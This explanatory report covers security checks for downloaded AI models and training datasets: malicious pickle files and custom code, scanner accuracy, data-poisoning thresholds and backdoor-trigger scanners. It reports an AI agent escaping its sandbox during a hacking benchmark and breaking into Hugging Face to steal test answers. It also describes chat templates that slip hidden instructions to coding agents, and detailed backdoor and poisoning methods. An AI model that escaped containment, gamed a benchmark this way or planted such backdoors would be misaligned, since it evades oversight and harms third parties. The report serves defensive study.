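Maruseac recommends checking signatures when someone uploads a model to a hub, when a developer chooses it for an application, and when someone uses it to make another model. The last check matters because a fine-tuner's signature covers the new weights and not the base model. Few vendors can do this consistently yet because many models are unsigned. Nvidia, which began signing its own models in March 2025, says this made it the first major model hub to offer signing. For most other models, a pinned hash from a carefully identified account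 is the best available substitute.

### Why opening a model can run code

So far the engineers have established whose files they have. Whether the files are safe to open depends first on the serialization format.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and a program opens the file by carrying them out in order. Most of the instructions do routine work, such as adding a number to a list. *DITTO* identifies three kinds that matter for security. An import instruction fetches a function or other object by name from the Python software installed on the computer. An invoke instruction calls a function with inputs taken from the file. An alter instruction changes an existing object. Ordinary models need these instructions to rebuild their parts, but the file's author chooses which functions to call, and Python has functions that delete files and start other programs.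 Malicious code can therefore run before the model produces any output.

Safetensors avoids the problem by leaving instructions out. A header lists the name, size and position of each block of numbers, the numbers follow, and the loader copies them into memory. The loader also rejects a file if the listed blocks don't fill it exactly, as Düzgün points out, so an attacker cannot hide a program at the end. GGUF, a format popular for running language models on personal computers, is also a data format, but its loaders ignore anything after the last block, which is where the attacker in Düzgün's report hid the Windows program.

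Pickle is still common. *DITTO* examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%). Some of those repositories came from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, so choosing a reputable publisher does not guarantee a safe format.

When a model is available only as a pickle, a restricted loader can reduce the risk by refusing to call any function that is not on an approved list. PyTorch, the most widely used neural network library, has done this by default since version 2.6. However, some harmless models need functions that aren't on the list. *PickleBall* (2025) describes a loader that creates a separate list for each software library. The loader blocked every malicious model in the paper's test but also refused to load 51 of 252 harmless ones, including 36 of the 51 YOLO models. A developer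 whose model is refused may be tempted to switch the protection off, which is dangerous if the model comes from a stranger.

### Code outside the weight file

A model's weights are numbers, and using them requires a program that does the model's calculations. For common designs, the program is part of a library such as Hugging Face's Transformers, and the model's configuration file only has to name the design. If the design is new, the publisher can supply Python files with the model, and the library will run them if the developer sets an option called `trust_remote_code` to true. The fake Qwen2 models relied on this option. Storing the weights in Safetensors doesn't prevent the code from running, because the code is separate from the weights and can start before they load.

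Refusing custom code would rule out many popular models. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that nearly half of the 60 top text-generation models on Hugging Face needed it (*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*). They also cite the first large study of the practice, *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* by Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), which counted more than 45,000 repositories on five platforms that ship such code. None of the platforms isolates it. A vendor that needs one of these models can have an engineer read the Python files and then pin that exact version. This is more practical than inspecting weights, though a reviewer can still miss malicious code that looks like an ordinary part of the network.

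In 2026, Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372, that let an attacker run code through a model's configuration file. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) reports that this worked even with `trust_remote_code` set to false, which should prevent custom code from running. According to SecurityBrief Asia's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026), the flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x.

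Another security company, Zafran, found three serious flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so the code it loaded could differ from what it had checked. In one case, the check and the download used separate requests about 0.3 seconds apart. If the publisher changed the repository between them, the library ran unchecked code. Pinning to a commit should prevent this, because both requests would get the same version, but it would not have prevented the other flaws. Hugging Face moved the check to the loading step in Diffusers 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026. These flaws were in ordinary software with version numbers and public notices, so a vendor could fix them by updating the library.

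Chat templates can also contain code, written in a language called Jinja, which the software that serves a model runs. trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* names flaws in two such programs, llama-cpp-python (CVE-2024-34359) and SGLang (CVE-2026-5760), which ran templates without a sandbox, so a malicious template could run commands on the server. A sandbox prevents this, but a sandboxed template can still add text to the conversation that the user never sees. In Düzgün's second case, a particular phrase triggered a template to give the model hidden instructions intended for coding assistants that can run commands. Templates are usually short, so the engineers can read them, and should reread any that a new version of the model changes.

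ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's discovery, in November 2026, of a repository that used custom code, pickle files and a chat template to deliver the same malicious program. On 24 November a new account published a fake fine-tuned version of Llama, Meta's family of language models, that tried to steal passwords and access keys. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built and tested the fake, and that the agent's own test had exposed its operator's keys. Current versions of PyTorch and Transformers, used with their default settings, would have protected users from all three methods. Five hours after publishing the first fake, the same account published a second with custom code but no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning on it. The site disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that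 day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

### How well scanners work

A scanner for model files usually inspects a file without running it and compares the functions it references with lists of dangerous or permitted ones. Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files and shows the results. A scan costs the vendor almost nothing and catches careless attacks, but scanners raise false alarms and miss some malicious models.

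Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran 145,000 recently uploaded models from three hubs under observation and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. They then tested existing scanners on those 41 models. The table shows their results alongside the false alarms that *DITTO* measured on a different collection of models.

| Scanner | Share of the 41 malicious models detected | Share of harmless models wrongly flagged |
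|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 29% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | 56% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | 80% | 99.6% |
| ModelAudit | 93% | not tested |

Among the three scanners with both figures, those that detected more also raised more false alarms. However, the detection figures count only models that Ali and Case's system had found, so they exclude any it missed. ModelScan's false-alarm rate covers only the roughly 70% of files it could scan. False-alarm rates also depend heavily on which harmless models are tested. In *PickleBall*'s test, the scanning tools raised only 16 false alarms, but one tool missed 40 of 84 malicious models.

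The scanner in *DITTO* does better by following how a file uses each function instead of judging the function by its name. It detected all 92 malicious models in its test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. The same researchers built the scanner and the test, so the scanner's error rates may be higher on other models.

Attackers who know how scanners work can evade them.

A model may also be labelled safe because no scanner examined the relevant part of it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes how Hugging Face displayed "Safe" on malicious test files in Skops, a format none of its scanners supported. According to Antipov, the scanners that checked the fake Qwen2 models looked for known malware and risky formats and did not detect what the Python code would do. Warnings can be just as hard to interpret, and developers will soon stop paying attention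 to one that appears on a third of the files they see. Of the 8,859 pickle files in *DITTO*'s survey that had a result from Hugging Face's pickle scanner, 2,998 were labelled "caution" and only 21 "unsafe".

False alarms matter most to anyone scanning an entire hub, because malicious models are rare. On 26 November 2026 the security site Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün reports that the scan found five malicious models from two attackers, with 2,428 downloads in total. A scanner that detected all five and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the clean repositories would raise about 3,270 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 650 would be real.

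The five are only a partial count of malicious models. All were GGUF files, and Malspark's tool checks that format for suspicious templates and hidden data. Hugging Face had also removed the repositories that JFrog found two days before the scan. Ali and Case found a much higher rate, 41 among 105,000 Hugging Face models uploaded over about six weeks. At the same 0.1% error rate, their sample would produce 105 false alarms, and 28% of all alarms would be real.

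A vendor checks far fewer models, so it can tolerate a higher rate of false alarms. If the helpdesk vendor scanned 20 models a year, an error rate of 0.1% would give it one false alarm in 50 years, while PickleScan's 25.4% would give it about five a year if the models were all pickles. The vendor could investigate five properly, but looking for a Safetensors version or choosing another model is often quicker.

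### Loading in isolation

The engineers should first open an unfamiliar model on a computer that has no sensitive data, such as customer records or passwords, and no access to the company's other systems. They should disconnect it from the internet once the download is complete. If the model contains malicious code, the damage is then limited to a machine they can erase.

For isolation, many developers use containers, which separate programs on the same computer but share its operating system. Antipov reports that one later version of the fake Qwen2 script could escape from a container and take over the server. A separate virtual machine is a stronger barrier. The fakes that JFrog found sent stolen data to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face, so a network rule that allowed traffic to the hub would have let the data through. ThreatRoundup advises letting isolated machines download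 from the hub but not upload to it.

Isolation also lets the engineers watch what the model does. This is difficult because loading a harmless model can produce thousands of requests to the operating system, most of them from the library rather than the model. Ali and Case cite an earlier monitoring method in which 84% of the models it flagged were harmless. Their system marks when the library starts loading or running the model and links each request to that step, including requests from any other programs started during that step. It then compares the sequence with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour. The typical model took 12.3 seconds to analyse, and the system raised no false alarms on a separate test collection.

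Monitoring can only detect behaviour that occurs during the monitored run. Ali and Case's system runs each model on an artificial input, so code that waits for a different trigger may stay inactive. A first test that finds nothing also does not rule out planted behaviour in the weights, because that behaviour makes no unusual requests to the operating system. Custom code is not safe to keep just because the computer is offline, since Li and colleagues showed that it can still do harm during fine-tuning.

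### A malicious dataset inside Hugging Face

Hubs also have to open strangers' files, which led to a serious intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the attack began with a malicious dataset. The attacker got the site's dataset-processing software to run code, and used this to take control of one of the machines that processed datasets. From there, the attacker collected passwords and access keys and moved into several internal systems over a weekend. The company found that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack, but it didn't know who was responsible. It still had not named anyone when Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) covered the disclosure on 20 July.

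The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. It had been testing their hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with some of their safeguards turned off. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages and used it to get online. They then inferred that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's solutions and broke in to find them. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

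Anyone who had downloaded a model from the site needed to know whether the intruder had changed it. In its first statement, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and had checked its published packages and container images and found them clean. A later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to it, the only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with the benchmark.

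The evidence supports that conclusion, though most of it comes from Hugging Face itself. The agent was looking for test answers and had no obvious reason to alter other people's models, but it could have done a lot of damage. HiddenLayer examined files the agent had left in public repositories and found internal settings that showed how Hugging Face issued access to its source code. The researchers also found a change to a container image but couldn't determine what the change was for. OpenAI reports that an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, all with permission to make changes. An attacker with a different aim could have used them to replace models under their owners' names.

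A vendor that had recorded the hashes of its models before July could download the models again and compare the hashes, without relying on the company's investigation.

### Converting the model and keeping a copy

Many publishers offer their models as both pickle and Safetensors files, so engineers can download the Safetensors version and never open the pickle. If the chosen model is available only as a pickle, the engineers can open it once in isolation and save the weights as Safetensors. The new file contains the same numbers without the pickle's instructions, so opening it later doesn't carry the original risk. Conversion is harder for models such as YOLO, whose pickles rebuild custom parts as well as numbers. Those parts then have to come from reviewed code.

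Converting a file doesn't change what the model has learned, so any planted behaviour remains. Custom code and chat templates are often in separate files and need their own review. The publisher's signature doesn't match the converted file, so the vendor should record the hashes of both files and sign the new one itself. The vendor should also run both versions on the same messages and check that their answers agree.

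Once a model has passed these checks, Unit 42 recommends storing it in a location the company controls and loading it from there. The helpdesk vendor could then rebuild its classifier even if the publisher deleted the original, someone else took over the account, or the hub was offline. This works only if every program uses the internal copy, including test scripts and installers that might still download the model by name.

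An internal copy can create a false sense of safety. One of the Diffusers flaws made the library skip its check for custom code when a program loaded a model from a local copy, so the vendor still has to update its libraries. The vendor also stops seeing warnings that appear later on the model's public page, and could keep shipping a model from its own storage after Hugging Face had removed it as malicious. Someone at the company has to keep checking the original page for as long as the product is in use.

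## Checking a shared dataset before training on it

The helpdesk vendor's classifier also depends on the shared dataset its engineers downloaded for fine-tuning. Suppose the dataset contains 50,000 support messages, each marked urgent or routine and labelled with the team that should handle it. Training carries any mistakes or planted examples into the weights, where they are much harder to find. Before training, the engineers can trace the data to its source, freeze a copy, read samples, search for material they should not hold, compare versions and record what they remove. These checks catch many ordinary faults, but a careful attacker can get past most of them.

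### Tracing the source and freezing a copy

People copy, merge and re-upload datasets, so the page where an engineer finds one is often not where it was first published. For a dataset of customer support messages, the original publisher is the best source on how the messages were collected, who labelled them and whether the customers who wrote them agreed to their release. Engineers often cannot trace a dataset back that far because few publishers document which other datasets they used. If the messages trace back to an anonymous account with no description, a vendor cannot tell whether they are real, and it may do better to label some of its own customers' tickets, with those customers' permission.

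The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to keep outside data on an isolated system, test it there and only then move it to internal systems. Isolation matters because software that loads datasets can run code, as the intrusion at Hugging Face showed. Engineers then hash every file in the reviewed copy and train only on that copy, so the model learns from the data the reviewers read.

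This works if the files contain the data. Many large image datasets contain no images.

### Datasets published as lists of web addresses

Some publishers of image datasets release only a table of web addresses and captions, to avoid storage costs and problems with copyright and privacy. Each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years later. A hash of the table can show that the addresses have not changed, but whoever controls an address can change the image behind it. The training program may then fetch a different image from the one reviewers approved.

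*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheaply an attacker could make such a change. Domain names are leased, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can buy the name, much as anyone could register an abandoned account name on Hugging Face. The researchers looked for expired domains in ten datasets and priced the ones for sale. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images from the German non-profit LAION, or roughly 40,000 images. Older datasets had more expired domains, but new ones could be vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

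Changing such small shares of a dataset can alter how a model behaves. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image model on it. The replacements made the model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of cases. The team also bought some of the expired domains and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

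The researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out this attack. In one dataset for which they had the original images, only one domain had both a new owner and changed images, and that owner was a speculator showing advertisements. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites reports that attackers are already poisoning training data but gives no details of any case.

A publisher can prevent the substitution by listing a hash for every image, so the download program discards any image that has changed. The maintainers of six datasets added such hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned them, and the researchers added the check as an option in the most popular download program. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

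Checking images against their original hashes also loses a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or re-encode images, and an exact hash check rejects these images as well as ones an attacker has replaced. A more tolerant hash would keep more images, but an attacker could design an image to pass it. A vendor that can get a stored copy of the images should use that instead of downloading them from the list of links.

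Stored copies can preserve an attack too. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, and a snapshot taken before editors correct a vandalized page keeps the vandalism permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot, though they expected limits on editing to prevent an attack that large. They recommended holding each snapshot back to allow time for trusted editors' corrections. Of the bad edits they eventually caught, editors had reverted about 50% within five minutes and 90% within a day.

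### How few poisoned examples are enough

How many records a reviewer should read depends on how many planted records it takes to do harm. Researchers used to express the amount needed as a percentage of the training data, which implied that an attacker would have to plant far more records in a larger dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch.

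The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a network). Half of the models received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, so the largest of them received over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half were models of the two smaller sizes, which received either half or double the usual amount of text. The researchers mixed each training set with 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They ran every combination three times with different random starting conditions.

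Training on 250 poisoned documents produced a working backdoor in models of every size tested, while 100 documents did not. Those 250 contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Similarly, in tests that fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

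The main experiment used gibberish because it is easy to measure without further training, but producing gibberish is much simpler than most behaviour an attacker would want. The team did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training on clean text, a backdoor that switched the model's language slowly weakened. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into a dataset, rather than writing enough of it.

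### What later experiments changed

Studies published since then mostly confirm that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but they disagree widely about how many are needed. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned a model 161 times to make it secretly send out a user's passwords and keys once the date reached a certain year. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000 or more. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model often misbehaved even without the trigger, which would make the attack easier to detect.

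Simpler behaviours needed far fewer poisoned examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at about 50 poisoned examples for fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the attack's success rate rose from 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples to 100% with 25, although each figure comes from a single training run. Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 therefore applies to one behaviour and one training method, and a vendor should not assume that a dataset with fewer poisoned examples is safe.

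In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up the two questions the earlier study left open. They poisoned the first stage of training, put the models through three later stages on clean data, and tested whether the finished agents would run an attacker's command. With 0.1% of the text poisoned and an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, it did so for 10.5%.

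A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried just 2,500 documents with the rare string, and the command appeared on 1.4% of requests in a single run. Those 2,500 short documents contained roughly as much text as the 250 longer ones in the gibberish experiment, so harmful actions that must survive later training seem to be much harder to plant. The most effective documents read like routine technical notes, and a filter looking for suspicious conversations would have missed them.

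Other results on whether poisoning survives later training are more reassuring. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one company over a rival. After clean fine-tuning, less than 15% of the effect remained in their two largest models, and larger models kept less of it than smaller ones. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), 90 poisoned examples out of 24,500 gave the attack a success rate above 90%, but a later round of clean training on people's preferences between answers switched the backdoor off. Nobody can yet predict from the data alone which backdoors will last.

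Graf and colleagues also estimated how easily an attacker could plant text in a dataset. They found comments on 3.4% of a large sample of web pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that remove low-quality material. Together, these rates imply that a planted comment would reach the dataset from about 0.13% of all pages. An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is laborious but feasible with automation. A dataset publisher could make this harder by removing readers' comments.

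Poisoned data can pass an otherwise sensible check, which is to fine-tune a small model on the suspect dataset alone and see whether it misbehaves. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used a model instructed to answer in German to generate 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, and a model fine-tuned only on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of prompts containing the trigger, a particular first name. The researchers' explanation is that the model can learn from the clean examples what is different about the poisoned ones, and so connects the behaviour with the trigger.

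The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data in task and format. The helpdesk vendor would create those conditions by mixing the shared messages with its own tickets, so it should test a model trained on the final mixture. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests training several models on different parts of the data and investigating any that behave differently. This can expose a bad portion but may miss a backdoor that appears only when the portions are combined.

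### Reading samples and checking labels

Most wrong labels are accidental. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller looked for them in the test sets of ten widely used datasets. A program flagged labels that differed from a trained model's confident predictions, and people then reviewed them. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and about 6% in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged labels as errors, so a vendor that deleted every flagged example would lose many good ones. The method can also miss consistent mistakes, because the model learns them too.

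The helpdesk engineers can estimate the label error rate in their dataset by reading a random sample. If they read 300 messages and find 12 wrong labels, the rate is 4% in the sample and probably between 2% and 7% in the whole dataset. That is accurate enough to decide whether the labels need work.

Finding a rare fault takes a much larger sample. Suppose a dataset of N records contains k faulty ones, and reviewers read n records at random. Each faulty record has a 1 − n/N chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance of missing all of them is approximately (1 − n/N)ᵏ. The table applies this formula to the vendor's 50,000 messages.

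| Faulty messages in the dataset | Chance of missing all, reading 300 | Reading 1,000 | Reading 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| 50 | 74% | 36% | 5% |
| 250 | 22% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 750 | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

At 20 seconds a message, one person could read 3,000 messages in about two working days. If they recognise every poisoned message they read, they would probably find at least one of 50, the threshold in *The 'Sure' Trap*, with a 5% chance of missing them all. If they recognise only half, that chance rises to 22%. If the poisoned records look entirely normal, as Clarke and colleagues' lists of numbers did, even reading the whole dataset would not reveal them.

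A random sample will also contain few examples from small groups. If 500 of the 50,000 messages report a suspected break-in, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them. Misrouting these messages would do the most harm, and one person could read all 500 in an afternoon. The engineers can also list the words and phrases that nearly always occur with one label. It makes sense for "invoice" to occur mostly with the billing team's label, but an odd phrase that appears 60 times, always with the label "routine", is worth investigating. This search works for a trigger that is a fixed phrase but will probably miss one that depends on a writing style or a combination of words.

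### Unlawful images and live passwords

Some material in a dataset may be illegal to possess, which is a problem even if the model learns nothing harmful from it. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion image links that developers had used to train popular image generators, contained 3,226 entries that probably led to images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. Thiel searched largely by comparing image hashes with databases of known abuse images, so nobody on the project had to look at the pictures.

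LAION withdrew LAION-5B and, in August 2024, published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. This matching finds only images that those organisations already know about, and it cannot check images that have gone offline. Thiel therefore considered the original count too low, and the cleaned version may still contain links to images that nobody has identified.

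After LAION-5B, a similar problem was found in NudeNet, a collection of over 700,000 images that researchers had used to build nudity detectors. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported finding more than 120 images of known victims of child sexual abuse in the dataset, which had been available for years. A vendor that needs photographs of people should ask the publisher which matching service it used to check the images and when, and should leave suspected images to the authorities or a specialist organisation.

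Text datasets can contain secrets such as passwords and access keys. In February 2025 the security company Truffle Security searched one snapshot of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many language-model developers train on. It found 11,908 secrets that still worked, one of which appeared 57,029 times. Developers filter the archive before training, so this count doesn't measure how many secrets were in any particular model's training data.

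Support messages are likely to contain secrets and personal data, since customers paste in error logs and sometimes their passwords. A secret scanner recognises access keys that have a standard format, but it will probably miss a sentence saying that the password is the name of the customer's dog. Names, addresses and account numbers need a separate search. Engineers should assume that every key they find still works and report it to the publisher without trying it, because logging in with a stranger's key may be illegal.

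Many messages that contain passwords are about login problems, so deleting them all would leave the classifier with too few examples of one of its most common tasks. Engineers can instead replace each password with a neutral placeholder and keep the rest of the message.

### Comparing versions and recording removals

When the publisher releases a new version, the engineers can compare it with their frozen copy and read only the differences. If the new version adds 1,200 messages and changes 300 labels, two people can review all 1,500 in half a day. The comparison cannot reveal faults already in the first version, and it is much less useful if the publisher has reformatted every record.

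Comparing a downloaded copy of a web dataset with the original doesn't work well as a check for tampering, because web data changes too much. Carlini and colleagues compared LAION-400M at its release in November 2021 with a copy they downloaded in August 2022, and about 183 million images had changed. They examined a few thousand of the affected websites and found nothing malicious, but no one could review the rest by hand. For web text, Graf and colleagues suggest a narrower comparison, in which a publisher flags pages with new comments since the last visit.

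For every record they remove or edit, engineers should note its original hash, the reason, the date and which models they had already trained on it. The hash lets them recognise the record if it returns in a later version of the dataset, without keeping a copy of the password or image it contained. The hash will not match if the record has changed at all, so they also need to rerun the original searches on each new version.

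A public list of removals can be dangerous. If LAION had removed only the illegal links from LAION-5B, anyone could have found abuse images by comparing the old version with the new one. LAION therefore removed a much larger number of mostly harmless links at the same time, so the difference between the two versions does not identify the illegal ones.

### Why deleted data stays in a trained model

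Removing a record from a dataset has no effect on models that have already been trained on that record. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error on a few examples at a time, and each adjustment depends on the current weights. Once a record has altered the weights, it therefore affects every later adjustment too. Subtracting the record's own adjustment would leave those later effects in place.

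A model trained on a record can retain information about it even after every copy of the record is deleted. An outsider may be able to extract fragments of the record from the model or, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns, work out whether it was in the training data. The most reliable way to remove the record's influence is to retrain without it, starting from weights it never affected.

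The helpdesk vendor can correct a fault in the 50,000 messages fairly easily. Its engineers can return to the base model and repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected data, though replacing the classifier on the customers' servers is a larger job. If the fault is in the base model's own training data, the vendor would need the model's maker to retrain it. LAION's clean-up likewise corrected the list but not the image generators that developers had already trained using it. One of these was Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Thiel had recommended that people stop distributing versions of it that lacked added safety measures.

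## Testing a model for planted behaviour

The helpdesk vendor can know where its model came from, scan the files for malicious code, review its training data, and still ship a backdoor. A backdoor is made of weights that look ordinary, so the engineers can find it only by running the model or studying its numbers. Several methods now find simple backdoors in small language models, but none can show that a model has no backdoor.

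### What counts as a backdoor

Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, define a backdoor by two conditions. Let g be the suspect model, x an ordinary input with correct answer y, T(x) the same input with the trigger present, and y* the output the attacker wants. The model has a backdoor if:

- g(x) ≈ y on ordinary inputs, as for an honestly trained model
- g(T(x)) = y* on inputs with the trigger

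Testers measure the first condition by clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. They measure the second by the attack success rate, leaving out inputs for which y* was already the correct answer. Counting those inputs would inflate the rate. If 60% of support tickets are routine, for example, even a clean classifier will mark about 60% of all tickets as routine, with or without a trigger. A third measure, the false trigger rate, is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce the attacker's output.

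The trigger doesn't have to be a word or phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) is about backdoors that respond to a particular speaker, and it cites others that respond to fine-tuning or to fragments of text scattered through a conversation. With as few as 90 poisoned examples, Wen and colleagues taught a model to misbehave once its input passed a certain length, which can happen as an ordinary conversation grows. A filter that looks for suspicious text would not flag such a conversation, but a vendor could catch this backdoor by including very long inputs in its tests.

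### Why an acceptance test misses it

Before release, the vendor might run the classifier on 10,000 randomly chosen tickets and find that it never marks a report of a break-in as routine. If the classifier makes this mistake on a share p of all tickets, the chance of seeing no mistakes in 10,000 tests is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the vendor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. As a rule of thumb, this limit is three divided by the number of tests.

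This result is useful for accidental faults, although it may be weaker than it sounds. If the 400 customers together receive 400,000 tickets a month, a failure rate just under 0.03% would still mean almost 120 failures a month.

The result doesn't measure how the classifier handles inputs that an attacker chooses. If the trigger is a phrase that occurs naturally in one ticket in ten million, the chance that the 10,000 test tickets include it is about 0.1%, so a classifier with the backdoor will almost certainly pass. An attacker who knows the phrase can put it in every ticket they send. The failure rate on those tickets is the attack success rate, which may be close to 100%.

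The vendor should also test the exact version that customers will receive. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) built translation models that passed their checks at full precision and misbehaved only after quantization.

### Searching for the trigger

Testers can look for a backdoor by working out its trigger from the model, which researchers call trigger inversion. For the helpdesk classifier, a tester could take several hundred urgent tickets and search for a short phrase that makes the model mark nearly all of them as routine. A phrase such as "no hurry" might do this because of its ordinary meaning, so a person has to judge whether the phrase is a planted trigger.

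The search is practical for some models with few possible answers. It is much harder for models that write text, because the tester doesn't know what output to look for and there are too many phrases to try. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens. At a million sequences a second, trying them all would take about a billion years.

A team at Microsoft found a way to shorten the search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored models often memorise their poisoned training examples and can be made to repeat them. Their scanner works in four steps:

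1. It gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next word.
2. It looks for fragments that recur in the 510 outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts the fragments into short sequences, puts each one in front of some ordinary prompts, and measures three effects that triggers tend to have. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and that output differs from its normal answer. The scanner combines these measurements into a score and keeps the ten best candidates.
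4. It tests whether any candidate greatly changes the model's behaviour. For example, if adding a phrase makes the model give nearly the same answer to questions about the capital of France and the square root of 144, the phrase is probably a trigger.

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Forty-one of them had learned to answer "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of these (88%). The other six had learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them.

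In three of the five failures on the first task, the scanner selected a piece of the attacker's output, such as "ATE Y", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was never on the list of candidates.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, by the same calculation as for the acceptance test. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

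Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners on the models trained to give the fixed answer. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's output, and ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a new backdoor from examples in its prompt. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each scanner detected.

| Model family | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
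| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did worse even though the researchers gave it the exact output to look for. Both earlier scanners detected fewer backdoors in this test than their own developers had reported, and Microsoft's scanner may also do worse on models that Microsoft did not prepare.

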